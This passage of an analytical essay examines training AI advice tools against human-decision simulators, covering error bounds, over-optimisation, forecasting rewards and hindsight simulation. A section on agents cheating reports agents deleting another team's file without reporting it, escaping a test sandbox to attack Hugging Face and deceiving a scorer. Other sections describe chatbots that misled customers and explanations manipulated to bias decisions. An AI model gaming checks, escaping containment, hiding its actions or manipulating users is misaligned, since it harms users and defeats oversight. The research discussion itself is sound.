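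HD-RL, the method that Shu and colleagues used to train hints on recorded human decisions, fits this description. Its simulator predicted 71.0% of decisions about texts it hadn't seen, but GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 had written the hints in that test. During training, the simulator scored hints from Qwen, whose writing changed with every update, so the test didn't measure the simulator's accuracy on those hints.

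A developer can't avoid the problem by keeping to familiar advice, because training is useful only if it finds better advice than the records contain. The damage depends on how large the simulator's errors are and which messages they affect.

### How much a wrong simulator can cost

Suppose we value each decision from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Let V(*m*) be the average value of the decisions that people make after reading message *m*, and let S(*m*) be the simulator's estimate of it. Let ε be the largest gap between the two for any message the tool can produce. The tool picks message *p*, which has the highest estimate, although message *b* is really the best. Then

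V(*p*) ≥ S(*p*) − ε, because the simulator overrates *p* by at most ε

S(*p*) ≥ S(*b*), because *p* has the highest estimate

S(*b*) ≥ V(*b*) − ε, because the simulator underrates *b* by at most ε

Putting these together gives

V(*p*) ≥ V(*b*) − 2ε

The tool therefore loses at most twice the simulator's largest error. If that error is 0.03 and the best message would lead 70% of people to the right decision, the chosen message would lead at least 64% to it. The loss can be this large when the simulator overrates a worse message and underrates the best one. Once the largest error reaches 0.5, the bound allows a loss of 1, so it guarantees nothing.

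A simulator's errors do no harm if they affect every message equally. If it overrated every message by 0.2, it would still rank them correctly. GRPO, the training algorithm used in most of these experiments, subtracts the average score of a group of messages from each message's score, which removes any error common to the group. A simulator can therefore greatly overestimate how well messages work on people and still train a tool well, as long as it is right about which messages work better than others. The objection's first step is too strong as it stands.

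The bound, however, depends on the simulator's largest error across all the messages the tool can produce, which nobody can measure because a language model can produce almost any text. Developers measure the average error on past data, which can be small even when some errors are large. Suppose that one message in a thousand contains a wording that makes the simulator overrate it by 0.4. This adds only 0.0004 to the average error, too little for any test to detect. But HD-RL's training run scored about 27,000 sets of hints, and a run of that size would include the wording about 27 times even if training never made it more common. Each time, the message would probably score highest in its group, so training would make the wording more common. If it eventually appeared in every message, the average error on the tool's advice would be about 0.4, while the error on the past data would not change.

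### The optimiser's curse

Even without such a flaw, the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, which decision analysts call the *optimiser's curse*. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and usually both contribute.

Suppose a tool drafts 100 explanations for the same case. On average, an explanation would lead 60% of people to the right decision, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across explanations. A simulator predicts this percentage for each explanation. Its errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and they are independent of the true values and of one another. The tool uses the explanation with the highest predicted percentage.

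| Standard deviation of the simulator's errors | Predicted accuracy of the chosen explanation | Accuracy that people actually reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect simulator) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

In the middle row, real differences between the explanations and the simulator's errors each have a standard deviation of 0.05, so the predictions have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.071. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's predicted accuracy is 0.60 + 2.51 × 0.071 ≈ 0.78. Half the variance in the predictions comes from real differences, so on average half of the winner's lead over the mean is real, and its actual accuracy is about 0.69. When the errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, they account for four fifths of the variance, and only a fifth of the lead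 is real.

Searching through more explanations makes the predictions more misleading. With 10,000 explanations and errors of 0.05, the winner's predicted accuracy is 0.87 and its real accuracy is 0.74, and the gap grows from 0.09 to 0.14. But people still do better with this winner than with the best of 100. Under these assumptions, a developer who trusts the simulator gets less accuracy than predicted, but the tool keeps improving. A developer who knows the size of the errors can correct the forecast by discounting the winner's lead.

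The assumption of a bell curve matters because it makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that one of the 100 explanations contains a phrase that confuses the simulator, which predicts an accuracy of 0.90 when the real accuracy is 0.45. If the other errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the tool will choose this explanation almost every time, and people will do worse than if it had picked one at random, which is an example of over-optimisation. A few extreme errors can therefore make training against a simulator harm users rather than just disappoint the developer.

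Role-played simulators do make large errors of this kind. In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that simulated customers often abandon their assigned goals. One accepted a refund in store credit, contrary to its instructions. Another was supposed to have no credit card details to hand, but made some up when the agent asked. An agent trained with such customers could earn high rewards for offering store credit, or for demanding details that a real person couldn't provide. Across several open models, the simulators failed on 10% to 40% of the parts of their goals. Training them to keep track of their goals raised the success rate by up to 14.1 percentage points, so developers can reduce these errors once they know what to look for.

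### Policies that fit only one model of people

Researchers encountered this problem long before large language models existed. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues studied spoken systems for booking flights in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005). They fitted three user models to 697 recorded conversations between 97 people and four hand-designed systems, then trained a policy against each model for 100,000 simulated conversations. The simplest model predicted a user's next move only from what the system had just said, while the most elaborate also represented the user's goal, memory and satisfaction.

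Each policy could earn up to 200 points for obtaining and confirming four details of a flight, and lost one point for every turn it took. The policy trained with the simplest user model scored 129.9 when tested with that model, but only 62.9 when tested with the most elaborate one. The best hand-designed system had scored 108.2 with real people, so the first test alone would have made the policy look like a clear improvement.

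The policy had learned to repeat a detail back to the user, such as the destination, and then wait. People in the recordings had replied to turns that contained such a repetition, but the simplest model couldn't learn that a repetition alone often gets no answer. The more elaborate model seldom replied to a repetition alone, so the policy kept wasting turns. This is a small example of the objection, because the simulator had learned from old turns and gave the wrong response to a new kind of turn.

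Policies trained with the two better models also did well with the simplest one, which suggests that skills learned with a good simulator carry over. But all three policies had another fault. They began by asking for all four details at once, whereas the hand-designed systems asked for only 24% to 43% of the missing details at a time. People are unlikely to answer so many questions together, and none of the user models allowed for this. Testing the policies with one another's user models therefore couldn't expose the fault, which Schatzmann and colleagues found by examining what the policies did.

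*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) reports a similar dependence on the training partner in a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks coordinate their work in a shared kitchen. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies, but when paired with a model fitted to human play, they did significantly worse than agents trained for such a partner. The pattern was weaker with real people but still present, so training with even a simple model of people helped. In a separate test, however, a planning program benefited from a human model only when it had the exact model it would be playing with, so a small mismatch can sometimes remove the benefit.

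A developer who compares two tools by their scores with the simulators that trained them may even choose the worse one. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) point out in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* that a system trained with a demanding simulator may score lower than one trained with an easy simulator, yet do better with real people because it has practised on harder situations.

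### When people adapt to the tool

In the problems discussed so far, the simulator is wrong about people who stay the same. People may also change because of the tool. Economists call this problem the *Lucas critique*, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new economic policy.

The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In some periods, higher inflation went with lower unemployment, so a government might try to create jobs by letting prices rise faster. But once workers and firms expect the extra inflation, they include it in their wage demands and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. The old data were accurate for the old policy, but the relationship broke down because people's behaviour depended on what they expected the government to do.

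The way a tool gives advice is also a policy that people adapt to. Suppose the clinicians in Nairobi changed their treatment after 60% of AI Consult's red warnings and 20% of its optional yellow ones. A simulator fitted to these records might predict that turning a yellow warning red would triple the chance that a clinician changes treatment, and training would then teach the tool to mark almost everything red. Clinicians who had taken red warnings seriously because they were rare would soon stop.

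A quick trial might miss this, because in the first week of constant red warnings clinicians would still respond as they had before, and the new tool would look like a great success. A simulator's misjudgment of an unfamiliar message is easier to catch, because it will show up the first time people read the message.

People adapted slightly even in HD-RL's short trial. Shu and colleagues showed participants the right answer after each decision, and the odds of a correct decision rose by about 0.9% with each text, or about two percentage points in accuracy over ten texts. The simulator's only inputs were the text and the hints, so it couldn't represent this learning. The change was small and helped people, but a simulator with no memory would also miss a harmful change.

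Economists responded to Lucas by trying to build models from things a policy is less likely to change, such as what people want and what they can afford. A simulator built the same way would model how trust forms. It might predict that a clinician relies less on red warnings when many recent ones have been wrong or trivial. Fitting it would require records in which the frequency and reliability of warnings varied. A single tool that always behaves the same way doesn't produce such records.

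### One human trial for thousands of scores

The regress ends when a developer tests the finished tool with people. A trial can show whether the tool's advice helps, so the developer doesn't need to verify every score the simulator gave during training.

Suppose that people decide correctly 55% of the time with the old tool and 60% with the new one. By the usual conventions, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of decisions needed for each tool is then

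(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

That makes about 3,060 decisions, which would cost about $245 at the 8 cents per decision that Vodrahalli and colleagues paid. Decisions that take longer would cost more. The simulator might meanwhile have supplied thousands or millions of scores.

The formula assumes that the decisions are independent. In HD-RL's trial, each group made between 1,282 and 2,488 decisions, but each person made about eleven, and a person's skill or carelessness affects all eleven. If any two decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, a trial with eleven decisions per person needs about 50% more decisions, for a total of 2,300 per tool. That is still far fewer than the number of scores used in a large training run.

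Such a trial tests the tool, and its result holds even if the simulator was badly wrong. But success doesn't show that the simulator would be good enough for a longer training run, which might produce wordings that never came up in the first run.

The developer can learn more by also comparing the simulator's predictions with people's decisions about the new advice. Shu and colleagues could still do this without recruiting anyone else, by running the simulator on the hints from the trial. HD-RL's group made 2,488 decisions, enough to measure its accuracy to within about two percentage points, or slightly more after allowing for repeated decisions. A large error in the simulator's predictions would therefore be obvious.

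Repeated trials bring back a mild form of the optimiser's curse. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a tool on 1,530 decisions each, and every version really leads to 60% accuracy. By luck alone, the best result will average about 62.3%. This error of about two percentage points is much smaller than the errors in the simulated examples, and a final trial with new participants removes the bias.

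### Limiting the damage between trials

Developers can also make the simulator harder to exploit. HD-RL averaged the predictions of five small networks, which helps if their errors differ. In the example with 100 explanations, suppose five simulators each have errors of 0.10. If the errors are unrelated, averaging reduces them to about 0.045, and people reach 69% accuracy with the chosen explanation instead of 66%. If half the variance in the errors is shared by all five, averaging reduces them only to about 0.077, and people reach 67%.

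HD-RL's five networks were probably similar, because they learned from the same decisions, used the same copy of Qwen to process text, and differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. If the records lacked a certain wording, all five might make the same mistake about it. Averaging their predictions also ignores any disagreement between them. A more cautious developer could use the lowest of the five predictions as the reward, so that a misleading phrase would have to raise all five.

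Another safeguard is to limit how far training can change the tool. Suppose the simulator's average error is 0.02 on the tool's original messages, and training makes no message more than five times as likely as before. The average error on the new messages then can't exceed 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. The original average error is therefore useful as long as the tool stays close to where it started, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the tool changes. Picking the best of 100 drafts can make a message up to 100 times as likely, which raises the bound to 2. That bound is useless because the error is on a scale from 0 to 1.

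HD-RL used GRPO's penalty for drift, a softer limit that doesn't cap the probability of any particular message. The penalty also measured drift from the wrong model, the original Qwen, when people had reacted to hints from three other models. A developer could fix this by having the untrained tool write the advice for the first round of data collection. A strict limit, though, prevents good changes along with bad ones.

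Retraining the simulator on people's reactions to the new advice answers the objection more directly, because the advice is then no longer new to the simulator. Kirchner and colleagues did something similar when they retrained their verifier on the sneaky prover's latest solutions, but they could label those solutions with an answer key, while a decision simulator needs new decisions from people. At the rate that Shu and colleagues' website attracted volunteers, collecting 3,000 decisions would take about 17 days. Ten rounds would take more than five months and use 30,000 decisions, more than one for every set of hints that HD-RL scored. In a run with 5.3 million scores, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, 30,000 decisions would be fewer than one for every 100 scores.

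The new data has to come from people. Some researchers have let a simulator and a dialogue system train each other, but Shi and colleagues warn that the two may learn to exploit the task together. For example, a simulated patient might learn to describe symptoms in whatever form the adviser handles best. Both would then score well without the adviser becoming more useful to real patients.

Testing a tool with simulators it didn't train with takes fewer resources than any of this. In Suh and colleagues' writing study, such a test revealed most of the weakness that a human trial later confirmed. But it can miss a problem that every simulator tolerates, as with the flight-booking policies, where every user model accepted four questions at once. If a tool fails with a second simulator, it has probably learned the quirks of the first, but a tool that passes may still be exploiting a mistake that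 both simulators make, particularly if they come from the same language model or the same records.

Records of real conversations offer another inexpensive check. Schatzmann and colleagues measured how closely each recorded conversation followed a trained policy, then tested whether the closer ones had gone better. The correlation was 0.28 for the policy trained with the most elaborate user model and 0.16 for the one trained with the simplest, the same ranking as in the other tests. But this method can't assess behavior that no recorded system tried. If none ever asked for four details at once, for example, the records can't show how people would have reacted.

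### Agents cheat on checkable tasks too

The objection compares simulators with an ideal that checking programs don't meet either. Agents sometimes satisfy a task's checks while violating its intent, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as *reward hacking*. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of what models can do and found it in all of them (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*).

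In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often different models cheat. The company gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists further results from the same test.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
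|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance.

Cheating in this test includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and didn't report it. In a much more extreme case in July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000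 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

A checking program therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent has done what its users wanted, so it would be unfair to reject simulators merely because a model can exploit them. The low rates at the top of the table also suggest that developers can keep cheating rare even when models could exploit the rewards. But Gray Swan tested finished models on its own tasks, so the figures don't show how much the models exploited their rewards during training.

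Developers can also catch a cheating agent more easily than a tool that exploits a simulator. A scenario's designers know what the agent is allowed to do, and they can see in a log that it deleted a file. If a tool has learned a phrase that raises a simulator's prediction without helping anyone, the transcript looks like ordinary advice, and a developer has to observe people's decisions to find the problem. Fixing a simulator also takes longer than fixing a test suite. A developer can add a missing test and run it on every earlier program, often within hours, but correcting a simulator requires recruiting people, recording their reactions and fitting the simulator again.

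### How far the objection holds

A developer can test a finished tool on a few thousand human decisions without trusting the simulator, so the claim of an endless regress of verification fails. In that sense, simulation does more than move the problem, because people only have to check the results from time to time instead of judging every message during training.

None of the replies refutes the weaker claim, that accuracy on old advice doesn't guarantee accuracy on new advice. Ensembles and limits on drift reduce the risk, and fresh data corrects the simulator after it has gone wrong. But even with these methods, a developer can't know in advance how long training can safely continue before the next check with people, because that depends on the simulator's largest errors on messages nobody has read yet. Checking too rarely may waste a training run, and checking very often loses most of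 the savings from simulation.

Checking a simulator also costs more when human decisions are expensive, which is when the simulator saves the most. If the decisions come from clinicians, for example, a trial with 3,060 of them is expensive. Those 3,060 decisions could still replace a far larger number, but collecting them costs much more than running a test suite.

How users adapt to a tool over time remains the hardest part to check. A trial in which each person makes eleven decisions can show how they respond to unfamiliar advice, but testing whether a clinician still reads the thousandth red warning requires a trial long enough to include a thousand warnings per clinician.

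## Decisions whose quality cannot be checked

Even a trial that followed clinicians through a thousand warnings would need someone to judge which of their decisions were good. The proposal's fourth premise is that decisions can be scored, and a simulator of people doesn't help score them. It may correctly predict that a law graduate will join a large firm after reading a tool's advice, but the developer still won't know whether joining was wise.

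### Predicting a choice and judging it

In the formula for the value of advice, a decision simulator supplies only the *response model*, which predicts what people will do. The value of each action has to come from the outcome check.

If the outcome check is wrong, a more accurate user simulator can make the tool worse. Suppose the check treats the second-best drug as the best. Training with an accurate simulator will then produce the advice that most reliably leads clinicians to choose that drug.

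Shu and colleagues could check outcomes almost perfectly because they knew where each text came from. Most of the other experiments also had known answers. Band and colleagues used trivia, Kirchner and colleagues used school mathematics, and a chess engine graded the moves that followed the chess tutor's comments. Suh and colleagues' writing study had no right answers, but it measured preferences rather than decisions. So the successes so far are evidence about predicting people, but they don't show that developers can score decisions when nobody has prepared the answers.

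Decisions differ in when, and whether, anyone can find out how good they were.

| Kind of decision | Example | Possible score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable now | Did an AI write this text? | Known answers | They exist only for questions that someone has already settled |
| Checkable later | Will interest rates rise this year? | Resolved past questions | A good forecast can look bad by luck |
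| Checkable later | Which treatment should this patient have? | Simulated consequences | The simulation may favour the wrong option |
| Contested or never settled | Should I become a lawyer? | The person's later endorsement | The choice changes the person who judges it |
| Contested or never settled | Should the minimum wage rise? | Expert rubrics | Experts disagree, and a rubric reflects its writers' values |

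The best way to score advice is to compare it with known answers, but people mostly want advice on questions that nobody has settled for them. For example, a teacher may suspect that a student wrote an essay and then had an AI polish it. Shu and colleagues' training data had only two labels, human and AI, so it contained no right answer for such a case.

### Learning from questions that have since been settled

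Developers train language models to forecast without waiting months for the outcomes. They use events that have already happened but are too recent to be in the model's training data. They give the model only information published before each event, ask for a probability, and score the answer immediately.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,120 such questions, generated from news reports. Most resolved within days or weeks. They trained the model with the same logarithmic score that Band and colleagues used, and tested it with the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the model's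 Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. A model seven times as large scored 0.211.

A second language model, the *resolver*, read later news and decided whether each event had happened. It never saw the forecasts, so the forecaster couldn't raise its score by persuading the resolver. Turtel and colleagues conclude that the resolver's mistakes only add noise, which is true of random mistakes, but the forecaster could learn consistent ones. If the resolver tended to answer "no" when an event received little coverage, training would teach the forecaster to give such events a low probability.

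Information matters as much as reasoning. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic describes training an open model on about 10,000 questions. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models, on a scale where 0 means always answering 50% and 100 means perfect foresight. Without Mantic's research notes and forecasting tools, the model gained 3 points instead of 7.

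*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the model search for its own information during training, with filters to remove anything published after the forecast date. The study used 2,113 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and the price serves as the crowd's probability. On 265 new questions, the trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. Training also brought the model's probabilities closer to how often events actually happened, reducing its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. But its forecasts on these questions were still not useful, since answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.250, better than either model, and the crowd scored 0.189. The researchers had chosen questions that the crowd considered undecided, and they hid the market price from the models.

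More elaborate systems do much better. By July 2026, several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison involves some extrapolation. Still, outcomes that become known only later can clearly support good forecasting tools.

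### The problem of luck

A single outcome is a poor guide to how good a forecast was. When a die lands on six, someone who said it was certain to do so scores better than someone who gave it a one-in-six chance. The one-in-six forecast scores better over many rolls, but each training step uses only a few outcomes.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) measured the effect of training on random outcomes, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One model learned from the true answers. A second learned only from random outcomes based on those answers, so an answer of 30 became 100 with a 30% chance and 0 otherwise. After 512 problems, the first model was right about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A model rewarded only for using the correct format reached about 67.5%, so the random outcomes had taught the second model nothing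 useful. When Levy trained models on how real events turned out, they came to answer 50% to every question. Training on market prices worked better, because a price is already a probability.

Luck may not have been the only cause. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, which undermines proper scoring rules. Turtel and colleagues and Mantic both left this step out. Levy's later essay, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, describes training a larger model on real outcomes, with search tools and without the division. The model outperformed leading closed models on 100 past questions. So luck makes training slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

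### From forecasts to decisions

Some decisions depend mostly on a good forecast. Someone choosing between a fixed and a variable mortgage mainly wants to know whether interest rates will rise. Their choice doesn't affect rates, so once it is known how rates moved, a developer can calculate how both mortgages would have turned out.

A treatment is different because it changes the outcome. If a patient takes an antibiotic and recovers, nobody observes what would have happened without it. A developer can compare similar patients who had different treatments, but luck can easily hide which treatment is better. Suppose drug A cures 70% of patients and drug B cures 60%. If one patient takes A and another takes B, they will have the same outcome 54% of the time, which doesn't distinguish the drugs. Only the patient on A will be cured 28% of the time, and only the patient on B 18% of the time. When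 the outcomes differ, they therefore favor the worse drug 39% of the time.

Past questions also raise a problem for the simulator, because people know how last year's election ended even though a language model may not. A developer who wants to record how people use advice about an election must either ask them before it happens and wait, or choose events so obscure that participants won't know the result. None of the forecasting studies above included a reader. Their models were rewarded for their own forecasts, and a model can forecast well without explaining its forecast in a way that helps anyone decide.

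### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

When the real outcome isn't available, a developer can ask people to rate the advice straight away, but they may not yet know whether it was good. For example, a customer who is wrongly told that a cheap television has every feature they want leaves the shop happy and finds out the truth at home. If they rate the advice before then, training rewards the shop's adviser for raising false hopes.

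Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). After the customer chooses, a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of actions, simulates what happens next. The evaluator sees this simulated outcome before rating the advice.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing among three products, such as televisions. The chatbot can see each product's price and eight features, some of them marked "not specified". The customer can't see the features and has to ask about them. The customer needs one particular feature and may also want the lowest price, and then buys one of the products or nothing. A larger language model plays the customer, the evaluator and the world model.

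The researchers scored each decision with a measure they call true utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

Suppose the customer needs 8K resolution, and the shop sells two 8K televisions, for $1,438 and $1,860, and a 4K television for $1,010. Buying the cheaper 8K television scores 1, and buying the more expensive one scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77. Buying the 4K television scores −1, which is worse than leaving without a television.

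Under ordinary training, the evaluator compared two conversations without seeing any outcome. Satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. By the end, a chatbot based on Llama 2 averaged 0.97 for satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, but −0.71 for utility. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something without the feature they needed. One chatbot told a customer that all three televisions could play 3D films, although that feature was not listed for the cheapest. When the evaluator learned whether the purchase had the required feature before comparing the conversations, the trained chatbot's average satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but its average utility was higher, at 0.18.

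Then 200 people used a newer chatbot, half with each of two versions. They read prewritten replies, made a choice and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
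| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the chatbots apart until they knew how their purchases had turned out. A developer who looked only at the first row would have slightly preferred the chatbot that misled its customers.

The experiment shows clearly that the timing of a rating matters. It is weaker evidence that simulated consequences can replace real ones, because a program could have checked each purchase against the shop's product table, as the researchers did to calculate utility. In that respect, choosing a television in this experiment is more like spotting AI-written text than choosing a treatment.

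The customers were also easy to simulate, because they had a fixed requirement and little to rely on except what the chatbot told them. In a separate check on ten scenarios, the simulated customers made the same choices as people 95% of the time. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were far less realistic, but patients are harder to simulate because they interpret their own symptoms and may doubt the advice.

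### Can an inaccurate world model still help?

No world model will be right about everything. Liang and colleagues argue that it can still help, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot wrote. A customer's expectations change when a chatbot exaggerates, but a world model that hasn't read the conversation predicts the same outcome for a given purchase whatever the chatbot said. Training therefore no longer rewards exaggeration.

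In one test that supports this, the researchers replaced the large world model with the small model the chatbot was based on, which simulated outcomes less accurately. Utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 obtained with immediate ratings.

The argument has a gap, however. The adviser can't change what the world model predicts for a given choice, but it can change which choice the person makes. In the two-drug example, suppose the world model predicts that drug B cures 80% of patients, when it actually cures 60%. The adviser then gets more reward whenever a patient takes B, so training will teach it to recommend B, and the recovery rate will be 10 percentage points lower than if those patients had taken A. The adviser may even recommend B without saying anything false, by mentioning only its real advantages.

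Even so, this is a smaller problem than an error in a simulator of readers, because any of countless messages might exploit that error. A patient may have only five possible treatments, and a developer can compare the world model's prediction for each with medical records, at least for common kinds of patient.

The protection disappears when the adviser invents the options. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a model to propose AI experiments and uses a "research world model" to predict how much each would achieve, so that they don't all have to be run. The world model's prediction depends on the proposal itself, so misleading wording can earn a proposal a high score. The training method limits the effect of extreme predictions and also rewards proposals for being valid, novel and varied. A tool that drafts a business plan or a legal strategy would have the same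 problem.

Simulated outcomes also omit whatever the person never learns. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two qualified, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it, and its racks were adjustable, so the simulated outcome didn't reveal the mistake. The purchase scored 770 / 950 = 0.81. Showing evaluators the details of every product would reveal that the cheaper one also qualified. For a choice of treatment or job, this would mean simulating what would have happened under every option the person didn't choose.

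The simulation must also run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that ratings made in hindsight approach ideal ones as the simulated period grows, if later events count for less. Most of a purchase's value becomes clear within days. But in a 40-year career where each year counts 5% less than the one before, the first six years carry only about 30% of the total weight. An evaluator who sees only those years might prefer a job that pays well at first but offers no chance of advancement. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of events need better simulations, and that people value the same outcome differently.

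### Decisions that stay contested

Even a perfect world model wouldn't settle whether someone should become a lawyer. It could show the salary, the hours and the friendships, but someone would still have to judge what they were worth, and the natural person to do that is the one who lived that life.

Later endorsement is at least better than immediate approval. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or lead them to act against their own values. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the risk was higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate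 or severe risk were more likely than average to receive a thumbs-up. Some people who had sent personal messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues saw only single conversations, so they couldn't measure how often people came to regret the advice.

Levy's essay proposes a reward based on later endorsement, with a model predicting what advice a person would be happy with after following it. Levy has included questions such as "If I do X, will I regret it?" in training, but tested the model on public events, so we don't know whether it gives better personal advice.

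A decision also partly shapes the person's later opinion of it. Someone who spends ten years as a lawyer acquires a lawyer's friends, skills and ambitions, and may be glad of the choice because of them. The same person might have been equally glad to have become a musician. If 80% of people would endorse either path, a tool can't use endorsement to choose which one to recommend. Training on endorsement could even reward advice that lowers people's hopes, since they would then have less to regret.

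For public policy, even this judge is unavailable, because the people affected disagree. A developer could ask experts to write a rubric for scoring how well someone reached a decision. The criteria might include whether the person considered who would lose from a higher minimum wage, or looked at the strongest evidence against their own view. Two people could then score equally well and vote differently. But physicians who reviewed the same Penda visits agreed only modestly about errors, and experts on a contested policy may agree even less about what belongs in the rubric. Training could also produce a tool that walks people through the rubric without improving their thinking.

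Separating the facts from the values may be more practical. Whether a higher minimum wage is good depends partly on its effects on pay and employment, and partly on how much someone cares about each. A developer can train a tool to forecast the effects and leave the weighing to the user. But if the government doesn't raise the wage, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right. A tool trained this way also gets no reward for helping people work out what they care about, which is often what makes such a decision hard.

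## Telling better judgment from compliance

Even when a developer can score a decision, the score doesn't show how the person reached it. The proposal's fifth premise is that a higher score means better judgment and not obedience. Whether this holds depends on what the reward counts. Suppose a clinician reads a warning that a patient doesn't need an antibiotic. A developer could reward four different things:

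- *Approval*: the clinician likes the advice and marks it as helpful.
- *Agreement*: the clinician does what the tool recommends and withdraws the antibiotic.
- *A correct decision*: the clinician withdraws the antibiotic, and the patient really didn't need it.
- *Sound judgment*: the clinician would also have kept the antibiotic if the warning had been mistaken, and will recognise the next unnecessary prescription without a warning.

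A developer can measure approval with just a rating, and agreement just by comparing the user's decision with the tool's advice. To tell whether the decision was correct, the developer also has to check the outcome. Measuring sound judgment requires finding out what people do when the tool is wrong and when it is absent.

### Two advisers with the same score

Imagine that clinicians choose between two treatments and are right 60% of the time on their own. Two advisers are each right 80% of the time. The nudging adviser makes its choice look so obvious and urgent that clinicians always follow it. The explaining adviser points to the facts in the record that support its choice. Clinicians follow it in 90% of the cases where it is right, and overrule it in 40% of the cases where it is wrong. Their accuracy is then

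0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.80

Suppose also that clinicians learn something from the explanations, so that their later accuracy without help rises to 70%.

| Measurement | Nudging adviser | Explaining adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the adviser | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement with the adviser | 100% | 84% |
| Accuracy when the adviser is right | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the adviser is wrong | 0% | 40% |
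| Later accuracy without the adviser | 60% | 70% |

A reward for correct decisions, like the one Shu and colleagues used to train hints, doesn't distinguish between these advisers. A reward for agreement favors the nudging adviser. Only the last two rows show the explaining adviser's advantage, and a developer has to run extra tests to fill them in.

### One simulator for helping and misleading

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) used the same models of human behaviour both to help people and to bias them. Their participants guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000, predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, or judged whether a text was biased or toxic. Each participant saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each feature or word contributed to that recommendation.

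For each task, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. Each network was trained on only about 600 to 1,200 decisions, 15 per person. The networks predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly.

Li and Yin then searched for the explanation most likely to produce a chosen decision. The search started from random scores and never used the AI, so the explanations didn't describe the AI's reasoning. The scores only had to add up in favour of the recommendation people saw.

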